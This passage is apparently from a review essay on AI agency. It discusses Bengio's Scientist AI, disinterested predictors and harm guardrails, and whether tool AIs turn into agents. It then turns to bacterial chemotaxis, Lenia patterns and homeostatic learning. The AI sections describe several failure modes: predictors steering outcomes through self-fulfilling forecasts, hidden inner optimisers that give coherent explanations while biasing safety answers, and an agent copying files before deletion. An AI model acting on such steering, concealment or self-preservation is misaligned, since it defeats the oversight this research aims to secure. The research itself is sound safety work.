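If the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. The system will fetch the key to a locked prize only if somebody rewards that step directly, so it can only be as far-sighted as the person who sets the rewards. It has no reason to stay switched on for later steps. However, a single step can still do harm if it consists of writing a long, persuasive message.

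### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed of these proposals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work on it, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues begin by dividing agency into three ingredients, which they call pillars:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can hardly act at all.
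- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, a system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one of them should prevent most cases. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. Its design is meant to eliminate goal-directedness and, as a second precaution, greatly reduces affordances, because the system's only "action" is to report a probability.

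They illustrate the difference between knowing and preferring with a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. They don't consider it goal-directed if training scores it by the probability it gave to the correct category, but they say it has a preference if its designers count one category twice as heavily as another. Similarly, a language model that has only learned the patterns of human text isn't goal-directed in their sense, but developers usually make it goal-directed by training it to follow instructions and please its users.

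Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to those that explain the data well and have short descriptions. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight. The inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. If two theories explain the evidence equally well and only one predicts that a drug will damage the liver, the reported risk reflects both. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't keep track of a plan.

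The project also changes how the system learns from text. A language model that learns to continue human writing learns to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Scientist AI instead treats a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it. For instance, the training data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth accelerates constantly upwards, and the system would separately estimate whether this is true. It could likewise learn from a threatening letter what angry people write without learning to write threats.

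### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses the component that produces the probabilities. The paper calls this component disinterested because its training gives it no stake in the consequences of its predictions.

Training scores the predictor against a fixed set of data. Nothing in the process may reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. This applies to the score, the rule for adjusting the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training may penalise a flu predictor for misjudging how a published forecast would affect vaccination, but may not favour a version because its forecasts led more people to get vaccinated.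 Developers also can't keep whichever version made the fewest errors after release, since that might favour one that had made the world easier to predict. They can record what happened after release and use it as ordinary data to train the next predictor.

To state this mathematically, they consider ways of relabelling possible futures that leave the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a relabelling, a predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant when

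*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every question *y* and context *x*. In other words, swapping futures that were equally likely at the outset makes no difference to how the predictor treats them.

One of their examples shows why accuracy isn't enough. A number moves up or down by 1 at every step. If the predictor announces a probability of moving up between 25 and 75 per cent, the actual probability becomes the one it announced. The predictor could therefore announce 75 per cent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. This would drive the number towards 10 without the predictor ever making an inaccurate forecast.

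In this example, up and down are mirror images. Let *b*(*z*) be the announced probability of moving up from *z*, minus one half. Consequence-invariance requires *b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), so an upward push at −5 requires an equal downward push at 5. The predictor that steers towards 10 violates this condition because it pushes upwards at both points. But a predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies it, because 0 is its own mirror image. The condition excludes a preference only if some relabelling of the future would expose it, a limit that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge.

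They require the training process to be consequence-invariant, but not every predictor it produces along the way. A half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors by accident. Their argument depends on training not favouring errors that happen to bring about some particular future.

### What the 2026 paper proves

The main theorem concerns a predictor whose answers must pass a guardrail, a check that can withhold them. Designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. For each answer, the predictor estimates the probability *p* of that event both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail converts both estimates into log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

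The guardrail relies on the same predictor that it checks, so a predictor that underestimated harm could approve its own harmful answers. The theorem calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit. It then groups predictors by their training score and proves that, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

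Here *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines long because most of the argument is in its assumptions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that a suitable *C* exists, and argue that it should be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They argue that *R* should also be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, for a mental-health chatbot to harm 100 users, the guardrail has to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that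 made all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Mistakes often share a cause, so a predictor that was bad at recognising gradual harm might misjudge all 10,000 replies. The real *R* could then be enormously larger than 10<sup>−20,000</sup>, though perhaps still small. Nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly for a realistic predictor. Researchers can test a claim that *R* is small by searching for dangerous predictors with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

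The result also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated errors caused by too little data, or interactions between several predictors. It measures harm by the best estimate the data support, which could itself be wrong. The paper specifies what converting raw text into labelled evidence has to achieve, but it doesn't give a finished method or report a trained system. It therefore gives a reason to think that a disinterested predictor could be safe, but no evidence that one would be as capable as today's language models.

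### Which experiment to run

A scaffold, not the predictor, takes all the actions. It may search databases, run programs or ask another AI model for suggestions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require the scaffold to make each choice using explicit criteria that people have audited. In the bank example, where either of two forecasts would be accurate if published, the scaffold could follow a written rule to prefer the less harmful one.

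Suppose some beekeepers want to know why the bees in their valley are dying. The predictor considers two theories, a pesticide and a parasite, equally likely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose choosing experiments by information gain, which is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the theories. For an outcome *Y* and a theory *T*, it is

*I* = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *T*)

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. The beekeepers could move some hives to unsprayed land. The predictor gives these bees a 90 per cent chance of recovering if the pesticide is to blame and 10 per cent if the parasite is. Before the experiment, recovery is as likely as not, so *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. Once the theory is known, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the experiment should yield about 0.53 bits.

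The scaffold makes the same calculation for two other experiments. It also checks each one against a named harm, the loss of the valley's wild bees, which has a 2 per cent chance of happening anyway. The guardrail's threshold α is 1.

| Experiment | Result if pesticide / if parasite | Information gain | Chance of harm | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move some hives | 90% / 10% recover | 0.53 bits | 2.1% | 0.05 | Recommend |
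| Recount next month | 60% / 50% decline further | 0.007 bits | 2% | 0 | Allowed, but uninformative |
| Spray the whole valley heavily | 100% / 0% die | 1 bit | 50% | 3.9 | Withhold |

Spraying the valley would be the most informative experiment, but the guardrail blocks it. The scaffold recommends moving the hives, and the beekeepers decide whether to move them. The predictor supplies every probability, but training never rewarded it for getting a particular experiment chosen. If the developers had instead trained an adviser by rewarding advice that pleased beekeepers, it might have learned to recommend whatever they already wanted to do.

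The arrangement as a whole has the goal of reducing uncertainty. If the beekeepers keep following its recommendations and reporting the results, it will move towards an answer and change its experiments when one fails. But the goal is in a formula that the beekeepers can read and replace. If they deleted the formula, the system would stop pursuing the goal, and the predictor would not need retraining.

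Real research complicates this because there are far too many possible experiments to list. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would train a second network to propose informative ones, scoring its proposals on outcomes simulated by Scientist AI. That network would learn to choose actions for their expected results, though only gains in knowledge would count. They recognise that even this aim could go wrong, for instance if an experiment tampered with the source of the measurements, and they would exclude such experiments from those the network may consider. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover this second network, so the claim that the system contains no learned goals is weaker here than for the predictor.

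### Why tools might turn into agents

In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that even if people could build tool AIs, agents would outcompete them. Agents would be more useful because they act, and would become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute.

A system can learn much faster if it chooses what to test. Suppose researchers want to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, among 1,024 possible doses. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range halves it each time and finds the answer in ten tests. Ten doses picked at random would leave a range of about 170 doses on average. Choosing computations helps in a similar way. A system that can spend an hour on a difficult question and a second on an easy one will usually do better than one that spends the same time on both.

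Neither advantage strictly requires an agent with broad goals. "Test the middle of the range" and the information-gain formula are both fixed rules. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also let their predictor work through intermediate statements, such as a sketch of a proof, before giving a probability. They would allow it to use tools only if success for any learned component that chooses between them is measured by better predictions, not by effects on the world. This recovers part of what Gwern said tool AIs would lack, although nobody knows how much.

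The economic argument is harder to answer. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite Gwern's point that few customers want excellent advice on which stock to buy for the next few microseconds, while many would like a machine that makes money. Requiring human approval also slows work down. If a task has 1,000 steps, and each takes a model five seconds and a person one minute to approve, the model works for about 1.4 hours and the approvals take nearly 17. Making the model twice as fast would hardly shorten the job, but removing the approvals would shorten it by more than 90 per cent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect that as AI makes other work cheaper across the economy, the tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks and the pressure to automate them will grow.

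Competition discourages companies from keeping people in the loop, since they may lose customers to companies that don't. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues add that governments face similar pressure from military rivals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports that Gwern and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both worried that these incentives would be too strong to resist, even if a safe tool were possible.

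### How the argument has fared

The economic prediction has held up well. *Governing AI Agents* (January 2025) already described AI agents as actors and not mere tools, but noted that they couldn't yet arrange an entire overseas holiday alone. Companies now sell language-model agents widely. Besides the Bun port, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Few customers would have wanted a tool that explained how to do this and then waited for instructions at every step.

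The prediction about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models acquired a great deal of general knowledge by predicting text that people had written, without choosing their own data or acting in the world. For a few years the most generally capable AI systems mainly answered prompts, which was closer to Karnofsky's picture than to Gwern's. Developers then added tools, loops and reinforcement learning on long tasks, and the same kind of model became the main component of agents. This suggests that broad competence can come before goal-directed behaviour, but also that developers may then add goal-directed behaviour.

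Grey and Segerie call the economic incentives "inexorable", which seems too strong. Biologists still use programs that predict how a protein folds, and drivers still use route planners. In both cases, the prediction or route is most of what the customer wants. The incentives are strongest where the customer wants a finished result and checking each step takes a lot of work. Even then, an agent can use a protein-folding program as one of its tools, so the program may remain in use as a component after people stop using it directly.

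### Whether a predictor in a loop is already an agent

Critics can object that separating the predictor from the scaffold achieves little. Anyone can ask a predictor what a skilled person would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, tell the predictor what happened and ask again. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by mistake.

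*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists features that make a system more agentic, including pursuing complex goals without instructions on how to reach them, needing little supervision, using tools, and letting a language model determine which step comes next. A predictor with none of these features can gain all of them when it is run in a loop.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't, but they reply that the separation still helps because it keeps the goal in the scaffold, where engineers can inspect it. How good this reply is depends on what the scaffold uses the predictor for. In the bee example, the predictor estimates outcomes and a short formula compares them, so anyone can see what the system is aiming at. If the scaffold instead uses the predictor to predict a skilled person's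 next move, the formula shows almost nothing about how the system will pursue the goal. The predictor might accurately report that a determined person would copy the files before somebody deleted them, and the scaffold would then copy them, even if the predictor had no preferences. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that instrumental goals could reappear when users ask for plans, and they rely on the guardrail to catch the dangerous ones.

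A predictor in a loop can be an agent. It is useful to distinguish loops that choose steps by a rule people understand from loops that rely on the predictor's knowledge of how agents behave to choose them. The second kind is much easier to build for an open-ended task, because nobody has to write down in advance what makes a step worth taking.

### Whether hard prediction needs a goal-directed search

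A deeper objection is that training a predictor for accuracy could produce a network that pursues goals internally, whatever its designers intended. This could happen if difficult predictions require search. To predict a chess champion's next move, a system has to work out which moves are good, and the best way to do that is probably to search for winning ones. To judge whether a mathematical statement is true, it may have to look for a proof.

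A predictor can search for ways the champion might win without favouring the champion or trying to change anything outside itself. The search is directed at a goal only within an imagined game, and it ends once the predictor has produced a probability. The world-model theorem doesn't show that such a predictor has goals in the real world, since a system can model how the world responds to actions without preferring any of the responses.

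Training might produce an internal search process, which AI safety researchers call an inner optimiser, with a goal beyond answering the current question. A network that tried to reduce its errors over the coming year might be as accurate in training as one that tried to answer the current question, but only the first would have a reason to influence the world.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser could do serious harm only by misjudging risk in a coordinated way. They argue that those mistakes would worsen its training score, and that training would never reward them for their effects. They also want the predictor to express its reasoning in statements people can check. But they concede that a network might represent things that its statements leave out, and that a hidden process could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

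Bengio, Cohen and colleagues add an argument from simplicity. Because every extra bit halves a theory's initial weight, a theory that needed ten more bits to include a hidden agenda would start with a weight 1,024 times smaller. Any computing the system spent on scheming would also be unavailable for prediction. The argument is reasonable for the theories in the world model, but less so for the network that approximates the answers, since nobody writes out its contents and counts the bits. A good predictor of human behaviour must also be able to represent goals and plans, so using that machinery for another purpose might add very little complexity. Researchers have found evidence of planning inside some trained networks, but only experiments on a disinterested predictor could show whether its planning would come to serve aims beyond answering the question.

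### Whether such a system would stay in use

At most, these objections show that nobody has yet built a system without goals that matches the best agents on open-ended work, and that such a system would be hard to verify. They don't show that a capable system without goals is impossible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise leaves open whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but says people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems anyway.

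A disinterested predictor would be fairly easy to convert into a goal-directed agent. Its safety guarantees concern goals that arise inside it, so they don't stop a customer from putting it in a loop and telling it to make money. A developer could also undo the design gradually without deciding to. Suppose a company trains two versions following the design's rules, releases both and keeps the one that customers prefer. This selects a predictor for the consequences of its answers, which the rules forbid. One such choice might do little harm, but a company that made one every month would in effect be training its predictor, slowly and expensively, to satisfy customers.

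Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that technical measures can't solve this alone, and they call for laws and international agreements. They also propose that Scientist AI could work alongside agents as a guardrail, estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. Buyers of such a guardrail have reason to want honest estimates but no reason to want it to have goals, so the spread of agents could increase demand for predictors without goals.

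Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so a developer would have to pay for a second powerful system whose main visible effect was to block the first one's actions. Customers would notice when it blocked something harmless, but they would rarely learn which disasters it had prevented. The easiest way to reduce complaints would be to raise the threshold. In the bee example, raising α from 1 to 4 would have been enough for the guardrail to approve spraying the valley.

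## Experiments with cells, chemical systems and simulated organisms

Tool AI and Scientist AI are attempts to remove goals from capable systems. Researchers who study bacteria, self-moving chemicals and simulated organisms start instead with systems simple enough to understand. They add or remove one mechanism and see what the system can then do.

### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims in longer runs when conditions improve. The signalling system that controls this starts with clusters of receptors in the membrane, which regulate an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the flagellar motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.

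With only this mechanism, a cell in sugary water would keep running whether or not the sugar was still increasing. Its receptors avoid this by adapting. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. Another enzyme, which CheA switches on, removes them. In a simplified model, let *a* be the activity of CheA, *a*<sub>0</sub> its normal level, and *m* the number of methyl groups:

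d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*<sub>0</sub> − *a*)

When the sugar concentration rises, *a* falls below *a*<sub>0</sub>, so *m* grows until *a* returns to *a*<sub>0</sub>. The cell then tumbles at its usual rate, however much sugar surrounds it. Because the tags lag a few seconds behind the sugar concentration, they reflect its recent level, and the cell responds to the difference between that level and the current one.

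This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, but it keeps the receptors sensitive rather than regulating anything the cell needs. Nothing in the loop detects whether the sugar benefits the cell.

### Swimming towards useless chemicals

In 1969 Julius Adler tested whether *E. coli* swims towards chemicals because it can use them. As *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* recounts, Adler found that the cell is attracted to some chemicals it can't metabolise and isn't attracted to others that it metabolises extensively. Some mutants were no longer attracted to a chemical but could still metabolise it. For decades afterwards, most researchers assumed that metabolism builds the receptors and flagella but that metabolism's current state doesn't affect where the cell goes.

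If that were a complete account, *E. coli* would not match the bacterium that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde counted as an agent in 2009, because that bacterium's metabolism regulates its swimming.

The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* fits their description much better. It isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but can't nourish it. If researchers block its ability to use one food, it stops swimming towards that food but still swims towards others. *E. coli* seems to fit the description only partly. Later experiments showed that it does swim towards glycerol, which Adler had reported it ignored, and that its response to oxygen depends on its metabolism. Even cells without most of the usual signalling proteins can perform a limited form of chemotaxis. So the same cell can meet the 2009 conditions in its response to oxygen but not in its response to a chemical it can't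 use.

### A cell with no receptors

In 2010, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated 100 bacteria to find out how well a cell could steer by its metabolism alone. Each bacterium contained a catalyst that used energy and raw material to make more of itself and that broke down over time. The probability of tumbling was proportional to the amount of catalyst, so a well-fed cell tumbled almost constantly and stayed where it was, while a hungry one wandered at random until it reached food.

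The cells gathered around the food although they had no receptors for it. When Egbert and colleagues then spread a second food evenly across the square, the cells stopped gathering around the first because they were already well fed. In a separate test, the researchers put different foods in two corners and then added a chemical that made one unusable. The cells left that corner and continued to gather in the other. The cells also moved away from a poison. When they lacked an ingredient needed to use a food, the food attracted them only after they had picked up the ingredient elsewhere.

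Egbert and colleagues imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell guided by its metabolism would approach the mixture and avoid either chemical alone, even if none of its ancestors had encountered them. A cell that relies on receptors would need special machinery for each of these responses.

The model shows that such a mechanism could work, but Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates partly to make it work. The simulated cells use no energy to swim and never deplete their food. The membrane is also an assumption, since no reaction in the model makes or repairs it. The model therefore tests whether a cell's needs can guide its actions, but not whether the cell makes itself an individual. Real cells may have a similar mechanism. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, though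 as of 2010 nobody had tested whether cells use this effect to steer.

### Whether attending to one's needs helps

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that a simulated cell guided by its own needs may or may not survive better than one that follows a fixed response to its surroundings, depending on the rule it uses. The cell starves if its catalyst runs out and bursts if it makes too much. Egbert gave it four rules, tuned each to work as well as possible, and counted the combinations of starting catalyst and food that the cell survived.

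| What the cell responds to | When it seeks more food | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Food outside | When food is below a set level | It can leave rich food while nearly starved |
| Amount of catalyst | When catalyst is below a set level | It can change course too late and burst |
| Change in catalyst | When catalyst is falling | It can settle close to death |
| Change in catalyst when catalyst is low, otherwise food outside | Depends on how much catalyst it has | Its rule is more complicated |

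The cell that responded only to food survived more starting conditions than the one that responded to its amount of catalyst. The cell that responded to the change in catalyst did better than either, and the one that used the combined rule did best.

The rule based on change is very close to Di Paolo's adaptivity, since the cell acts according to whether it is moving towards or away from breakdown. Its success suggests that adaptivity is useful as well as philosophically interesting. But the best cell spent part of its time following a response that did not depend on its metabolism. Another advantage of such responses is that receptors can detect traces of food too faint to affect metabolism.

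Egbert chose the level at which the cell bursts, and real bacteria may rarely or never die of overfeeding, so the rules might rank differently in another model. But the general reason for the result doesn't depend on that level. A cell's growth depends on both its own state and its surroundings, so a simple rule based on only one of them will sometimes give the wrong answer.

### Droplets that steer without a metabolism

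Martin Hanczyc, Takashi Ikegami and their colleagues made oil droplets that move by themselves. The oil contains oleic anhydride, which reacts with alkaline water at the droplet's surface to produce a soap-like substance. If the reaction runs slightly faster on one side, the surface tension becomes uneven and the liquid inside starts to circulate. The droplet then moves, leaving the used-up material behind, which helps keep its two sides different. If one region of a dish is more alkaline, the droplet tends to move towards it.

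This looks much like chemotaxis. It resembles metabolism-based chemotaxis in one respect, because the reaction inside the droplet drives its movement and the movement changes the reaction. Hanczyc and Ikegami suggested that such feedback might be a basis for self-regulation and even very simple cognition.

However, the droplet doesn't make all of its own parts. The reaction supplies some of the soap that coats the surface, but nothing replaces the oil or the fuel, and the droplet stops when the fuel is gone. The reaction also runs faster in more alkaline water, so the droplet presumably moves toward where its fuel will run out soonest, whereas a bacterium's swimming brings in more of what it uses up. The droplet therefore shows that something can follow a gradient by its own chemistry even when the movement serves no need.

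### The glider

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, contains patterns with nearly the opposite combination of properties. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step.

A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells. In one of its phases, it occupies the top middle cell of a three-by-three square, the right-hand cell of the middle row and the whole bottom row. Four steps later, the same shape appears one cell further down and one cell to the right, though the cells themselves have not moved. The pattern persists because each arrangement of "on" cells produces the next one in the cycle.

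The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has used the glider as a model of a self-producing individual since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). Beer et al. (2024) treat the grid's rule as a kind of physics, under which the glider is a closed network of processes that generates itself and its own boundary. They derive the limits of the glider's viability from this network, whereas Egbert had to decide when the simulated bacterium would burst.

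Those limits are narrow. Switching on the left-hand cell of the middle row in the glider described above turns the pattern, one step later, into a ring of six cells that never moves again. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* covers every possible interaction between the glider and its surroundings, including those it survives. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed many other self-maintaining patterns in the Game of Life and found that few recovered.

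Gliders also appear without anyone designing them. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer started from random grids and explained how the density of gliders changes as some form and others collide and disappear. The glider maintains itself, at least in terms of the grid, but it has almost no competence. Left alone, it travels along the same diagonal forever, and it does nothing to avoid obstacles.

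### Patterns that survive obstacles

Lenia is a smoother relative of the Game of Life in which each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. In the version that Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, used, ten rules determine how a cell changes. Each rule takes a weighted sum *K*<sub>i</sub> ∗ *A* of the values *A* around the cell, and a growth function *G*<sub>i</sub> turns this sum into an increase or a decrease:

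*A*<sub>t+1</sub> = clip(*A*<sub>t</sub> + Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*G*<sub>i</sub>(*K*<sub>i</sub> ∗ *A*<sub>t</sub>))

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of each rule, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Together, the rules have 132 adjustable numbers. Most choices of these numbers produce patterns that fade away or spread over the whole grid.

Hamon and colleagues automated the search for better patterns. Their program picked a target position and selected the rules and starting pattern that had so far come nearest to it. It then adjusted them by gradient descent so that a compact pattern would be at the target after 50 steps. It gradually chose more distant targets and later put them among randomly placed obstacles, which destroy any part of a pattern that enters them.

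In ten repetitions, the program produced 1,600 sets of rules and starting patterns. Of these, 486 gave stable moving patterns, and 261 of those survived at least 95 per cent of the obstacle tests. A random search using the same amount of computation tried 117,000 sets and found 30 stable moving patterns, 20 of them about as robust. The best patterns from the directed search survived many conditions absent from training, including noise, changes of size and grids with up to 48 obstacles. Fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them.

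These patterns have no sensors or control centre. When an obstacle deforms one, the deformation changes how the pattern grows. When Hamon and colleagues cut a piece out of a pattern, it regained its shape and moved off in a new direction. This suggests that the patterns tend to restore their shape more than to head for any particular place. The targets existed only in the search program, and a finished pattern contains no information about them, although an observer who saw it move round a wall might well think it was trying to get somewhere.

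The patterns also did things that nobody had selected for. Although each was trained alone, several stayed separate when they shared the grid with others of the same kind, and some collisions produced a third pattern that moved and survived like the other two. Hamon and colleagues suspect that the patterns stay separate because training discouraged them from growing too large. Abilities that training never rewarded can thus appear in a system far simpler than a language model.

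Hamon and colleagues call this sensorimotor agency. Their definition requires a system to form its own body, maintain itself as an individual, and behave functionally in its environment, which is less demanding than the 2009 account. The patterns don't need food or energy, so they have no need that could go unmet while they remain intact. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding such needs in future work.

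### Stability as a substitute for a goal

In 2000 Di Paolo described a simulated wheeled robot that used two sensors to approach lights. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, produced the robot's network of artificial neurons. The algorithm selected networks that steered the robot towards lights and kept each neuron's activity within a certain range. A neuron's connections changed only while its activity was outside that range.

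Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which is roughly like giving a person glasses that reverse the visual field. At first, the robot turned away from lights. Its neurons left their range, their connections changed, and the robot eventually approached lights again, although the algorithm had never tested a network with swapped sensors. *Applying homeostatic neural controller to multi-legged robot and adaptivity to novel disruptions* (2015) examined whether the method would also work for robots with legs.

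The robot had no separate instruction to recover its old behaviour. But the changes in its connections only had to produce some stable state, and a robot sitting motionless in the dark might have been just as stable. Regaining stability brought the robot back to the lights because evolution had selected for stability and approaching lights together. An engineer who relies on internal stability to keep a system doing its job therefore has to make sure that stability is linked to doing the job, and the link may fail in conditions that nobody tested.

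In another approach, a pattern of behaviour maintains itself. *Sensorimotor Intelligence and Habits in Simulated Artificial Agents*, a University of Auckland thesis, uses these self-maintaining habits to control simulated robots. A related controller, the iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, records what the robot senses and does at each moment and how both are changing. When the robot comes close to a recorded state, the record pushes it to move as it did before. Records fade with time, but repetition strengthens them.

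Suppose the robot rocks back and forth in front of a lamp. Each swing strengthens the records that produce the next one, and the pattern disappears if the rocking stops for long enough. The pattern is therefore precarious in the same way as the habit of running every morning. It produces the robot's movements, some of which preserve it while others let it fade. Some patterns can also adjust to changes in the surroundings in ways that help them persist.

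Such a pattern arguably meets all three of the 2009 conditions. The agent would then be the habit and not the robot, whose wheels and sensors last just as long without it. As with bacteria, it is uncertain whether the pattern adjusts because it is in danger of disappearing or merely responds to its surroundings in a way that happens to preserve it. Even if the pattern has an end of its own, it has very little competence, since it consists only of rocking in front of a lamp.

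### Training a body to stay in balance

Much more capable behaviour has come from homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which a system earns reward by keeping its internal state close to a set point. The drive *d* measures how far the system is from that point, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *d*(before) − *d*(after)

Suppose a simulated animal is short of 3 units of food and is 4 units too hot, and *d* is the ordinary distance from the set point. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal of 3 units reduces this to 4, for a reward of 1. If the animal were at the right temperature, the same meal would reduce its drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. A second such meal would raise the drive back to 3, for a reward of −3. The value of food thus depends on the animal's state, as it does for the simulated bacteria without receptors.

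*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proved that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the internal state stable. The proof requires the system to discount later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards on any route to the set point add up to the starting drive, so a slow recovery gives the same total reward as a fast one. With a discount factor of 0.9, removing a drive of 4 in one step gives a reward of 4, but removing half now and half at the next step gives 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8.

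In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2024) combined this reward with deep neural networks and tested it in two simulated environments. The trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state. An agent with vision also learned to pick out the parts of a scene that mattered for its survival. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) explain that whole-body movement develops in such simulations as a side effect of regulation, because the agent has to reach food before it can eat.

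They also describe a simulation in which an animal hears a bell shortly before it is exposed to cold. At first its body temperature drops each time. After training, it shivers at the bell, which warms it slightly in advance and offsets the coming cold. A system with a simple internal target can therefore learn to act on a prediction. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that, in a related model of foraging, changing the set point can cause a sudden switch between strategies. This is fairly good evidence that the system is steering towards the set point.

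Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin suggest that an agent of this kind can learn without a reward that someone defines outside its body. But a programmer still chooses the set point and how quickly the simulated body gets hungry. The designer's role is clear in *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which proposes subtracting a penalty for internal imbalance, weighted by a number λ, from the agent's task reward. If the designer sets λ to zero during training, the agent has no incentive to look after its internal state except where doing so helps with the task.

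In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) object that designers of curious machines specify the machines' motivations by hand, for example by rewarding novelty. They propose starting from survival alone and expect curiosity and a model of the world to develop from it. Designers would then supply fewer goals, perhaps only one, but they would still have to supply the goal of survival.

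### Comparing the cases

| System | Competence | Self-maintenance | Regulation of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Finds food in widely varying concentrations | Makes and repairs itself | Partly by its metabolism |
| Simulated cell without receptors | Finds food and avoids poisons | Renews its catalyst but not its membrane | By its metabolism |
| Oil droplet | Follows a chemical gradient | None beyond some of its coating | By its chemistry, but not according to need |
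| Glider | Almost none | Yes, in terms of the grid | None |
| Lenia pattern | Gets past obstacles | Yes, in terms of the grid | By changing shape when something disturbs it |
| Robot with swapped sensors | Learns to approach lights again | Keeps its neurons in an assigned range | By that range |
| Self-sustaining habit | Very little | Renews itself by repetition | Perhaps by its own persistence |
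| Simulated body trained for balance | Forages and can prepare for changes | Regulates its state but doesn't make its parts | By an assigned set point |

The glider maintains itself with almost no competence, and Di Paolo's robot is fairly competent though it makes no part of itself. Since neither property requires the other, these cases support the view that an AI system could be highly capable without having ends of its own in the biological sense.

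Competence without steering is harder to find in the table. Every system that copes well with disturbances does so by correcting its position, shape or internal state. But researchers look for systems that recover from disturbances, so they are unlikely to have reported a device that succeeded without needing to recover. These experiments therefore can't show that a disinterested predictor is impossible, but they do show that steering can require very little machinery, since a single reaction linked to a tumbling rate is enough.

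### Whether simulated self-production is real

One might say that a simulated cell doesn't make anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. The computer updates every square of the grid in the same way whether or not the grid contains a glider, a pattern that moves across it. The glider can do nothing if the power fails, and people have to keep the machine running.

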